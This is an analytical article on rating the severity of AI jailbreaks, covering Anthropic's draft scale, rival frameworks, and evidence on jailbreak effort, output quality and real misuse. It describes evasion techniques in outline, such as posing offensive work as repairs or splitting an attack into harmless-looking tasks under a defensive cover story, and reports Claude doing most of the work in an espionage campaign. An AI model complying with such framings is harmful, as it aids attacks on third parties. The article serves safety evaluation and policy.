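The scale has five levels: CJS-0 (none, or "informational"), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends severity to rise exponentially, with each level several times more serious than the one below. If each level were five times as serious as the one below, a CJS-4 jailbreak would be 125 times as serious as a CJS-1.

An assessor scores the jailbreak on four axes.

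| Axis | Question | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does one success take an attacker beyond existing tools? | Scanners, public exploit kits or weaker models can do the same | Expert-level output, or a large speed-up for experts, with severe consequences |
| Breadth | On how many targets, tasks and types of attack does the technique work? | One vulnerability only (scores 0) | Many different targets or types of attack |
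| Ease of weaponization | How much effort does it take to get from the technique to a running attack? | Skilled prompting and many retries | Works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily can an attacker obtain the technique? | It takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret (scores 0) | Already public, or so easy to find that it might as well be |

Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, adds a middle level of discoverability for techniques that testers can find with standard red-teaming effort. He gives Anthropic's examples for the two ends of the CJS scale. A publicly shared prompt that switches off a model's safety behaviour for many offensive tasks is CJS-4. A harmless example of SQL injection, a common attack on databases, is CJS-0 if it comes from ordinary tutorials.

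Capability gain depends on what the output adds for someone who knows hacking, while ease of weaponization depends on how well the attacker must know language models. Capability gain also depends on the quality of the output. If a jailbroken model lists fifty supposed flaws and only three are real, the attacker needs expertise to pick out the three, so the capability gain score is lower.

If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the finding is rated CJS-0, no matter how public or easy the technique is. Otherwise, the assessor adds up the four scores, and the total gives a provisional level. The assessor can use judgement to raise this level but never to lower it. For example, Anthropic would raise it if a single output is dangerous enough to require a response, if no fix is likely soon, or if the jailbreak becomes much worse when combined with other open findings.

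Adding the scores makes sense if they work like logarithms, so that adding them multiplies the quantities they represent. A jailbreak that works on ten times as many targets and is ten times as easy to obtain would then be a hundred times as dangerous. But if an attacker gains nothing, the danger should be zero whatever the other factors are. Adding scores can't produce that result, so the draft needs its separate rule for zero gain.

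The rule does not help when the gain is just above zero. A public, simple and broad technique with a tiny gain can get the same total as a secret, narrow one with a very large gain. An assessor who finds this absurd may raise the secret technique's rating but may not lower the public one's.

### Log4Shell in 2021 and today

Anthropic's appendix describes three versions of a hypothetical jailbreak that gets a model to find Log4Shell at different times. Two are set in December 2021 and assume that no other tool or model could find the flaw, so the capability gain is large. A technique that found only this one flaw would score 0 for breadth, but the assessor could raise the final level, because Anthropic gives a new, hard-to-find critical flaw in widely used software as a reason to do so.

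In the third version, a jailbroken present-day model finds the same flaw. Scanners now find it too, so the capability gain is zero and the finding is rated CJS-0.

Log4Shell's CVSS score is still 10.0, since a server running an old version of Log4j is as easy to take over as ever. The CVSS and CJS scores are compatible because the server's owner uses CVSS to judge how serious the flaw is, while the model's developer uses CJS to judge how much the jailbreak adds to what attackers already have.

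A CJS rating therefore needs a date. A jailbreak rated CJS-3 in March could fall to CJS-0 by December without being fixed, because free tools could provide the same help by then. This is reasonable for a measure of what the jailbreak adds, but it also makes a slow developer's unfixed jailbreaks look less severe over time.

In the 2021 examples, Anthropic can assume that no other tool could find Log4Shell, but someone rating a new jailbreak has to check whether other tools can do the same thing. Finding one freely available tool that can shows that the jailbreak adds no capability, while ruling out such a tool would require testing all of them. In practice an assessor will test a handful and could easily miss one that matches the jailbreak, which would make the rating too high.

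### Two findings on the scale

Amazon's finding on Fable 5 and AISI's on GPT-5.6 Sol show how much a jailbreak's severity rating depends on capability gain. The scores below are illustrative and do not come from Anthropic, OpenAI or AISI.

| Axis | Amazon's finding, Fable 5 | AISI's finding, GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Zero on the flaws Amazon used, if Anthropic's comparison is right; unknown on harder targets | Probably above zero; size unknown |
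| Breadth | Above zero, since it worked on several flaws; otherwise unknown | High |
| Ease of weaponization | Unknown: easy wording, but several manual steps | Probably high; success rate unknown |
| Discoverability | High | Zero while AISI and OpenAI keep the technique secret |
| Level | CJS-0 on the published evidence | At least CJS-1 if there is any gain; exact level unknown |

Amazon's technique would score fairly high on discoverability, because the researchers only had to present the task as ordinary repair work. But if weaker models can find the same flaws and write the same exploit, the technique scores zero regardless of how easy it is to discover. Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* agreed with Anthropic that the jailbreak was minor at most, but acknowledged having few of the specifics.

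If the same wording got Fable 5 to find flaws that no other public model could find, the rating would rise several levels, because the capability gain would be large and the high discoverability score would now count too. With a common scale, Anthropic and the government would have known which test to run first, though the scale would not have settled their argument on 12 June.

AISI's jailbreaks for Sol were universal and kept working throughout long tasks, so they would score high for breadth. The capability gain is harder to judge. With its safeguards off, Sol completed a simulated attack on a company network more than three times as often as GPT-5.5, but an assessor would also need to know how well freely available models perform when a skilled attacker guides them.

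### How publication changes the rating

A technique that a trusted reporter keeps confidential scores 0 for discoverability, and one that is already public gets the maximum score. The finder can therefore raise the rating by publishing, without changing the jailbreak or the model. Pliny's public post in June would have scored higher for discoverability if he had included the method. The technique he withheld in July would have scored lower than a published one.

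Rating a jailbreak as more severe once it is public makes sense as a measure of current danger, since more people can use a technique once it is on X. But using that rating to set priorities could reward the wrong behaviour. If a researcher reports a jailbreak privately and stays silent, it gets a lower rating, and perhaps a slower fix, than if they post the prompt. The developer can also keep the rating down by asking for a non-disclosure agreement.

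Other people may also know a technique that was scored as secret. Pliny and Barton-Cooper came up with similar jailbreaks independently, so others may have a method even if one finder keeps quiet about it. An assessor could deal with both problems by rating the jailbreak twice, once as it is now and once as it would be after a leak, and the developer would then plan its work around the second rating.

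### When a rival's model sets the baseline

Anthropic measures capability gain against widely available tools, including other AI models, so a jailbreak adds less when competitors' models have weaker safeguards. Safeguards vary widely, according to FAR.AI's press release, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026). Finding a universal jailbreak cost about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The same search found none for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so the cost for those models was above $14,200.

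An attacker who needs only what Grok 4.5 can do has little reason to spend $14,200 on Fable 5. A new jailbreak of Fable 5 adds little for that attacker, so a low severity rating is correct. But Anthropic then gets a lower rating because another company's safeguards are weak. If that company improves them, an unfixed Fable 5 jailbreak becomes more severe.

The comparison can also become circular. Suppose two companies' models are equally good at finding flaws and far ahead of every other tool, and one technique jailbreaks both. If each developer counts the other's jailbroken model as an existing tool, both will report a capability gain of zero, even though attackers have gained a new capability. If the July claim of a jailbreak for every flagship is true, this could happen with that jailbreak.

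The simplest remedy is to compare the jailbroken model with what attackers had before anyone used the technique on any model. An assessor could then include an older, known jailbreak of a rival's model in the baseline, but not a jailbreak that uses the new technique. Anthropic's draft refers only to tools attackers already have access to, which allows this reading but does not require it.

### What the scale leaves out

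CJS covers only cyberattacks, so it doesn't rate jailbreaks that get a model to help with a biological weapon, the kind of jailbreak the two largest bounties pay for. A technique that worked for both subjects would be rated only on the cyberattacks it enables. Extending the scale to biology would be difficult, because testers can run an exploit against a copy of a program but can't safely check whether a recipe for a pathogen works.

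The newsletter Resilient Cyber argues that the rating omits another factor, the setting in which a company uses the model. The same jailbreak is a nuisance in a customer-service chatbot but an emergency in an agent that can change a company's live systems. A developer can't know every customer's set-up, so each business would have to adjust the rating for itself. The newsletter predicts that most won't, because most never adjusted CVSS scores either.

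The draft also gives little guidance on what should follow from a rating. Anthropic promises to start deploying preliminary measures as soon as it confirms a jailbreak in the most severe class, such as one that attackers are using to cripple power grids or banks, but it sets no deadlines for CJS-1 to CJS-3. An official who learned in June that a jailbreak was rated CJS-2 would still not have known whether to ask for a patch or switch off the model.

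### Who assigns the score

A developer that rates jailbreaks of its own model has an interest in scoring them low. Resilient Cyber compares this to software vendors maintaining the system that rates their own flaws, which it says some vendors do. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that, in their experience, developers listen to reports but dispute their severity, and decide alone when to update their safeguards. Techzine accuses Anthropic of "not-so-quietly bidding" to write the rules for the whole industry.

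Anthropic has already addressed some of this. It calls the scale an early draft, invites criticism from academia, civil society and government, and concedes that any scoring method will be imperfect. It also says that strong regulation, applied equally to all leading developers, should set the rules for the industry. Judgement can raise a provisional level but not lower it, so a developer that calculates CJS-3 cannot then announce CJS-1.

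That last protection is weaker than it looks, because the developer can still choose the tools and targets for the comparison that determines capability gain, and a finding that gets a zero for capability gain isn't scored any further. Anthropic's test of Amazon's finding may well be right, but outsiders can't repeat it from what the company has published. The scale would be more credible if the developer had to publish this comparison, or let CAISI or AISI run it, whenever it assigned CJS-0 to a disputed finding.

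On 26 June, CNAS proposed that two government agencies, CAISI and the National Security Agency, rate the severity of jailbreaks. They would receive reports, reproduce each attack and its variants, and test them on other companies' models before rating them. They would also authorise public disclosure. This would remove the developer's conflict of interest, but the agencies would need staff who can do this work within days, and finders like Pliny, who fear government bans, might stop reporting.

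### Rival scales and a joint framework

CNAS has its own four axes. "Universality" resembles breadth but extends across subjects such as hacking and biology. "Unlocks" is how dangerous the newly available content is, and "diffusion" is how many people can obtain or reproduce the technique. "Depth" separates jailbreaks that work for a single exchange from those that last through a long conversation or a long agent task, and it has no direct equivalent in Anthropic's draft.

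Depth is a useful addition, because serious attacks take many steps. CNAS gives an example from Fable 5's model card, in which AISI developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours but took days to extend it to longer agent tasks. Anthropic's scale could capture some of the difference under breadth, but an assessor might easily give both versions the same score.

*Jailbreak Evaluation*, from Mozilla's 0DIN, rates a jailbreak by how many vendors and models it affects, how easily an attacker can adapt it to other forbidden subjects, and how accurate and detailed the answers are. A jailbreak that works on every flagship therefore rates as more severe than one that works on a single model. Anthropic's breadth axis counts tasks and targets, so the number of models doesn't affect it. 0DIN's criteria also give a higher rating for a detailed recipe for a banned drug, whether or not the same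 recipe is in a library.

The AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS), from the software security organisation OWASP, covers much more than jailbreaks, including poisoned training data and misbehaving agents. It had reached version 0.8 by July. The newsletter Resilient Cyber calls AIVSS the most natural place for a jailbreak scale because of its scope and membership, and warns that every company and regulator could otherwise invent its own. The newsletter's author is a founding member of AIVSS and admits the bias. The founding members also include representatives of Anthropic, Google and Microsoft.

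In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, released version 1.0 of a Jailbreak Rating Framework, according to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*. Like CJS, the framework covers cyberattacks. Kumari, in *Explained*, says it aims to provide a common method for measuring attempts to bypass models' cybersecurity safeguards.

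The new framework closely resembles Anthropic's draft, but Tom's Hardware found no confirmation that Anthropic had helped to write it. It has four axes with scores from 0 to 3:

- Capability gain is 0 if existing tools do as well, and 3 if the jailbroken model can attack about as well as it could without safeguards.
- Capability scope is 0 for a technique that works on one action or target and can't be adapted, and 3 for one that works unchanged in at least two unrelated categories of attack.
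- Ease of deployment is 0 if an expert has to steer the model throughout, and 3 if a novice can start an automated attack with little effort.
- Ease of discovery is 0 if finding the technique takes a great deal of money, privileged access or special infrastructure, and 3 if anyone can look it up.

The first two scores measure severity and the other two measure likelihood. Together they produce a rating from low to critical. Capability gain limits how far the other scores can push the rating up or down. This should make it less likely that a trivial but popular jailbreak outranks a dangerous one, which was a problem in Anthropic's draft. The Forum also warns that a jailbreak with a score of 0 may still be harmful, and that a developer should handle it through its ordinary policies.

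The definition of capability gain, as Tom's Hardware reports it, compares the jailbroken model with other tools at the bottom of the axis and with the same model without safeguards at the top. A jailbreak that completely unlocks a mediocre model could therefore meet both descriptions. The Forum would presumably rate it 0, but it should state this in the definition. The Forum also counts other models with fewer safeguards among the existing tools, so a competitor's weak defences lower the rating here too.

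On the Forum's scale, AISI's finding on Sol would probably score 0 for ease of discovery because the testers had privileged access to the monitors. It also scores 0 under Anthropic's draft, because AISI kept the technique confidential. The two scores could differ if the text leaked. Anthropic's would rise to the maximum. The Forum's should too, since anyone could look the technique up, but only if the assessor rates how hard the text is to obtain now rather than how hard it was to find originally.

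Microsoft and Google, two of the partners Anthropic named in June, belong to the Forum, which published the new framework. But by early December, neither they nor Amazon appeared to have published a rating of a real jailbreak on either scale. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on version 1.0 in the meantime.

During the comment period, the Forum could test whether different assessors agree by having several teams, including some from outside the companies, independently rate the same twenty jailbreaks. Small disagreements matter more on Anthropic's scale than on an ordinary one. If each level is five times as serious as the one below, two teams that differ by two levels disagree by a factor of 25 about how dangerous a jailbreak is.

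## Whether early reports change the estimate of risk

A severity rating describes one jailbreak, but customers and officials usually want to know how dangerous the model is and whether the latest report should change their estimate of the risk. Testers get past the safeguards of almost every flagship model soon after its release, so a reader could have predicted most of these reports.

### An example with invented numbers

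Bayes' rule, a formula from probability theory, shows how far a piece of evidence should move a belief. The reader starts with a probability that some claim is true, called the prior. She then estimates how likely the report would be if the claim were true, and how likely if it were false. The rule combines these into an updated probability, the posterior:

posterior = (prior × chance of the report if true) ÷ (prior × chance if true + (1 − prior) × chance if false)

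A reader who is already nearly certain that a new model can be jailbroken becomes only slightly more certain after seeing a report of a jailbreak. In an example with made-up probabilities, the reader starts with a prior of 0.98 that some jailbreak exists. A report is 95 percent likely if one exists and 30 percent likely if none does, because people also post mistaken or faked jailbreaks. After a report, the probability rises to 0.931 ÷ (0.931 + 0.006), or about 0.994.

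Suppose the claim that a low-skilled attacker can get broad, expert-level help from the model has a prior probability of 0.10. Suppose also that a verified universal jailbreak is 50 percent likely to be found if the claim is true and 5 percent likely if it is false. Finding one raises the claim's probability from 0.10 to 0.050 ÷ (0.050 + 0.045), or about 0.53.

The universal jailbreak is stronger evidence, but the two cases differ mainly in their prior probabilities. Evidence that strong would have raised the probability of the first claim only from 0.98 to 0.998.

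Readers go wrong when they treat a screenshot of one forbidden answer as strong evidence that low-skilled attackers can get broad help from a model. Somebody is likely to post such a screenshot either way. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one is 95 percent likely to appear if these attackers can get broad help and 90 percent likely if they can't. Seeing it should then move a reader's estimate that they can from 0.10 to about 0.105. A failed search also changes the estimate. In the same invented example, if capable testers look for a universal jailbreak and find none, the probability falls from 0.10 to about 0.055.

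The 5 percent is the least reliable number in the example, because good testers find universal jailbreaks in well-defended models as well as in badly defended ones. If an expert team had a 99 percent chance of finding one when the claim is true and a 90 percent chance when it is false, its success would raise the probability of the claim from 0.10 to only 0.11. The amount of work such a team needed is more informative than whether it succeeded.

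### How long experts need

AISI, the British institute that tested GPT-5.6 Sol, has published the most useful measurements of the effort needed to find jailbreaks. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 states that AISI found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested, though the time its experts needed varied greatly.

| System | Type of harm | Expert time to find a universal jailbreak |
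|---|---|---|
| Unnamed leading system, 2024–25 | Biological | 10 minutes, with a publicly known technique |
| Unnamed leading system, released six months later | Biological | Over 7 hours, with a new technique |
| GPT-5.5, spring 2026 | Cyberattacks | 6 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, summer 2026 | Cyberattacks | Often "within hours", with inside information |

The first two rows differ by a factor of about 40, which AISI attributes to extra layers of safeguards and faster fixes for reported jailbreaks. The last two rows can't be used to extend this trend because they cover a different type of harm and, in Sol's case, the testers could watch the classifiers' decisions. The GPT-5.5 jailbreak also worked when the model acted as an agent over several steps, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*.

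A model can be well defended against one kind of misuse and barely defended against another. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by FAR.AI, AISI's Xander Davies described a case where jailbreaking took about 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. A report that someone bypassed a model's rules on fraud is therefore poor evidence about its defences against biological weapons. Davies also said that open-weight models are about 15 times easier to jailbreak than closed ones.

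A more capable model is not necessarily harder to jailbreak. AISI compared models' scores on a science test with their resistance to attacks in a public competition and found almost no relationship (R² = 0.097, so scores on one explain about a tenth of the variation in the other). The amount of work the developer puts into safeguards seems to matter far more.

The time an expert needs to find a jailbreak is an imperfect measure of safety. Seven hours is one working day for a specialist and would not deter a government's hackers. AISI expects a novice would need far longer, but a novice can copy a jailbreak someone else has posted. Each figure also comes from a single search by a skilled team, so another team might have taken half as long or three times as long.

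Whether testers find a jailbreak also depends on how they search. FAR.AI relied on known techniques and found no universal jailbreak for Sol (*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026). Together with AISI's results, this suggests that Sol resists people who reuse old jailbreaks much better than it resists experts who can see why an attempt failed.

### What attackers have actually done

The best-documented case of serious misuse is the Chinese state-sponsored espionage campaign that Anthropic made public in November 2025. The hackers told Claude it was helping a security company with defensive tests and split the attack into small tasks that looked harmless individually. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the work. The hackers got into only a few of their roughly 30 targets, and Claude's reports of what it had found sometimes included login details that did not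 work.

The campaign shows that evading a model's safeguards can contribute to a real attack. But the hackers used a plausible cover story and patience, rather than a jailbreak announced on release day. Seven months later, Amazon's researchers got past Fable 5's classifiers in a similar way, by describing security work as ordinary repairs. A report like Amazon's would have been more useful for foreseeing the campaign than any number of jailbreaks that produced Molotov cocktail recipes.

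Developers now plan for attackers who combine individually permissible steps into something harmful. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes users who do this across sessions, accounts and tools. Asking a model one forbidden question and recording its answer does not test for this danger.

Later cases are less certain. In June 2026, US officials suspected that people linked to China had gained access to Anthropic's newest models, but they released no evidence. Nobody appears to have publicly documented an attack that used any of the jailbreaks reported for GPT-5, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Fable 5 or Sol.

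This is mildly reassuring, but the public record is bound to be incomplete, so it is weak evidence of how often misuse happens, even though it is good evidence that misuse does happen. Each developer sees only the use of its own service and chooses what to publish. Developers can't see what people do with open-weight models on private computers, and attackers who succeed have good reason to keep quiet.

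### Whether jailbroken answers are any good

A jailbreak can get past a model's safeguards and still produce a useless answer. Researchers can't easily check whether instructions for a weapon are correct, so in *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained models to refuse harmless questions with known answers, in subjects such as maths and biology. They then jailbroke the models and marked the answers. Every jailbreak they tried got past the refusals on maths, but accuracy fell by as much as 92 percent, a loss they called the jailbreak tax.

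A year later, jailbreaking reduced the best models' performance much less. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models, using five sets of multiple-choice science questions. Haiku 4.5, the least capable model, lost an average of 33.1 percent of its normal score, while Opus 4.6, at its maximum reasoning setting, lost 7.7 percent.

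Part of the explanation is that 19 of the 28 jailbreaks disguise the request in a code, which Haiku 4.5 often failed to decode. The Opus models decoded more of them. With a jailbreak, Opus 4.6 still outscored Sonnet 4.5 without one on all five sets of questions. An attacker may therefore do better with a strong model that a jailbreak has slightly impaired than with a weaker model that answers freely.

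Boundary Point Jailbreaking, AISI's automated method, lowered Opus 4.6's performance by only about 2 percent. Zhu and colleagues also used it to send 25 harmful biology requests to each of three Claude models, and between 23 and 25 requests per model got past Anthropic's classifiers. Jailbreaks that made the model's work harder were not generally better at evading the classifiers, so a developer can't assume that the strongest attacks will also make the model's answers worse.

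Zhu and colleagues work at Anthropic, which makes these unflattering results more believable. The experiment may still overstate what an attacker would get from a jailbroken model. For each jailbreak, the team reported the best result from ten ways of asking the question, and an attacker without the answers would have trouble knowing which way was best. Multiple-choice questions are also easier than real projects. In a preliminary test on an agentic task, which requires many steps, some of the jailbreaks lowered Opus 4.6's performance by an average of 40 percent.

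How much a jailbreak reduces a model's performance on long tasks evidently depends on the jailbreak, since the best one from OpenAI's automatic search barely reduced Sol's score on long hacking tasks. The assumption that the answers are probably bad is no longer a safe reason to dismiss a report about a flagship model, though it may still be right for a small model or an elaborately disguised request.

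### A laboratory trial with novices

Correct instructions are of little use to someone who can't carry them out. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public randomised trial of whether AI models help novices do laboratory work. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience spent eight weeks attempting tasks that resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. One group could use only the internet, while the other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off.

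The trial therefore gives some idea of what a novice gains from the models once a jailbreak gets past the classifiers. Of the 77 people with the models, 4 (5.2 percent) completed the core sequence of three tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 (6.6 percent) without them. This difference could easily be due to chance.

The models may still have helped. Of the people who had them, 68.8 percent succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3 percent of those who did not, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. People with models also got further in 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks after the trial, they estimated that access to a model made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a slight hindrance) to 2.62 (a substantial benefit).

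The trial was too small to answer the question reliably. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 and 40 percent, but the tasks were much harder than they expected. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the core sequence.

The participants may also have used the models badly. They had four hours of training, 40 percent never uploaded a photograph of their work, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. AISI reports from its internal studies that novices can succeed at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help, and that those who used the model more did better. Hong and colleagues found no link between model use and success at growing cells, the only task on which they could test for one. AISI gives too little detail to settle the disagreement.

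The trial could also overstate the risk, because the researchers supplied a fully equipped laboratory and simplified some of the work, so a real attacker would face obstacles that the participants did not. But it could understate the risk from newer models. The models it tested date from mid-2025, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst case for frontier models. The trial is a good reason to doubt that a jailbroken model from that summer would have enabled an amateur to do a virologist's laboratory work. It is much weaker evidence about the flagships of late 2026, and it has no bearing on cyberattacks, where the model can do the practical work itself.

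### Why a more capable model changes the answer

The harm from a jailbreak can depend heavily on what the model is able to do, even when the wording, the number of attackers and the time to a fix are the same. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 20 attackers use a jailbreak before the developer blocks it. On a model that repeats public information, it raises each attacker's chance of a serious break-in from 1 percent to 1.1 percent, so the expected result is 0.02 additional break-ins. On a model that can find and exploit new flaws, it raises the chance from 1 percent to 11 percent, so the expected result is two additional break-ins, a hundred times as many.

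GPT-6 Astra is much closer to the second model. OpenAI rates it Critical for cybersecurity, its first model to reach that level. By the company's definition, with the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes a test in which the model built an attack that took over a computer when its browser opened a file.

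An outside evaluation supports much of this. Irregular, which had also tested Sol, gave Astra 226 challenges involving real software and hardware. Astra solved 86, compared with 34 for Sol. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* concludes that offensive use of the model could pose meaningful risk to real systems, although Astra did not succeed against any fully hardened target. OpenAI reported success against a hardened operating system in its own test, so the two evaluations disagree somewhat about the upper limit of what Astra can do.

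In August 2025, a reader could reasonably have dismissed a GPT-5 jailbreak that produced a recipe for a petrol bomb. An equally easy jailbreak that gave access to Astra's hacking abilities would be an emergency. As models improve, the risk grows even if the chance of a jailbreak stays the same, and it grows further because stronger models lose less of their ability when jailbroken (a smaller "jailbreak tax").

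Better safeguards can offset the risk from a model's greater abilities. OpenAI attacked several of its models with the same set of hostile prompts, without the classifiers it uses in production. Astra refused 91.5 percent of the prompts about cyberattacks, and Sol refused 59 percent. The comparison favors Astra because OpenAI wrote the prompts to defeat its earlier models, although half of them came from an automated attacker that it had not used in training. Astra does seem harder to jailbreak, but these figures don't show whether the difference is large enough to make up for its greater abilities.

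A jailbreak also adds less risk as freely available models catch up. AISI found in 2026 that two leading open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. AISI argues that safeguards on the best models are still worthwhile because they create an "adaptation buffer", a period in which defenders can prepare before an ability becomes cheap and widely available. On this view, a serious jailbreak in the first month does far more damage than the same jailbreak a year later, because it leaves defenders less time to prepare.

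### Noise, or a check on developers

One can reasonably argue for ignoring most early reports. They confirm what everyone already believed, and a tester who makes enough attempts can succeed even against a strong model. People who see an alarming headline with every release may stop reading before an important one appears, and developers who respond to each headline with a broader filter make their models worse for honest users. The June export order also showed how much harm an official's mistake about a narrow jailbreak can do.

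OpenAI calls jailbreaks "an endemic issue for AI models". AISI warns that a model's compliance with a harmful request may not indicate risk, because the answer may be wrong or too difficult for a novice to understand.

One argument for paying attention to early reports is that readers would otherwise have to rely on the developer's own tests, whose results depend heavily on who chooses the prompts. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that 94.3 percent of Sol's answers to its most severe biology prompts were not unsafe. In September, it reported that Sol refused 10.3 percent of severe biology prompts that attacker models had written to get past its models' defences. Both figures describe the model without its classifiers. They are compatible because the first set of prompts resembles difficult requests and the second resembles a determined attack, but only the first figure was available to readers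 in July.

OpenAI deserves credit for publishing the second figure, but it did so two months after the release, when it had a better model to compare. Outsiders who attack a new model in its first week can supply this kind of information while customers are still deciding whether to use the model.

Outside reports are most needed on models the public knows least about. For Astra, OpenAI reports that four private red-teaming organisations found no jailbreak that both unlocked forbidden behaviour and kept the model's abilities. It also says its own searches found new jailbreaks that drew out help with exploits, and that it then worked to block them. The card's account of jailbreak testing includes no result from AISI. Readers would therefore learn more from a careful outside report on Astra's cyber safeguards than from another report on a model that several independent groups have already tested.

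Both arguments are sound, but they apply to different reports. The complaint about noise fits the typical release-week screenshot and not the findings of Amazon or AISI, which led developers to change their safeguards. Readers who treat every report as an alarm, or every report as noise, will miss the information in the few good ones.

### Which reports should change a reader's mind

The most informative part of a report is who succeeded and how easily. Suppose a report documents that several people with no special skill, using ordinary accounts, got broad, expert-level help within an hour. If such a report were 30 percent likely when low-skilled attackers can get that help and 1 percent likely when they can't, it would raise the probability that they can from the invented prior of 0.10 to about 0.77. A report by specialists with inside information should raise the estimate much less, unless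 they needed only minutes or the text of the jailbreak has leaked.

The importance of a jailbreak also depends on what it lets a user do. It deserves attention if it keeps working throughout a long task with every safeguard running, a competent person has checked the output, and weaker models fail at the same task.

A report should also change the estimate of risk more if it contradicts a specific claim. A verified universal jailbreak of Fable 5 found in an afternoon would have cast doubt on Anthropic's bug bounty, which had found none, and on other claims that rest on it. A jailbreak that works again after a fix, or on the next model, casts similar doubt on the developer's fixes. Evidence that attackers are already using a technique matters more than nearly any other evidence, because researchers no longer have to guess whether anyone would use it.

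The estimate of risk should depend little on how soon after release a report appears, how famous the person posting it is, how many articles cover it, or how shocking the forbidden topic sounds.

Several reports count as several pieces of evidence only if they are independent. In the invented example, a verified universal jailbreak raised the probability from 0.10 to 0.53. If a second team independently found a different jailbreak, and it were equally strong evidence, the probability would rise to about 0.92. If the second team had only rerun the first team's prompt, it would have confirmed a result the example already assumed was real, so the probability would stay at 0.53.
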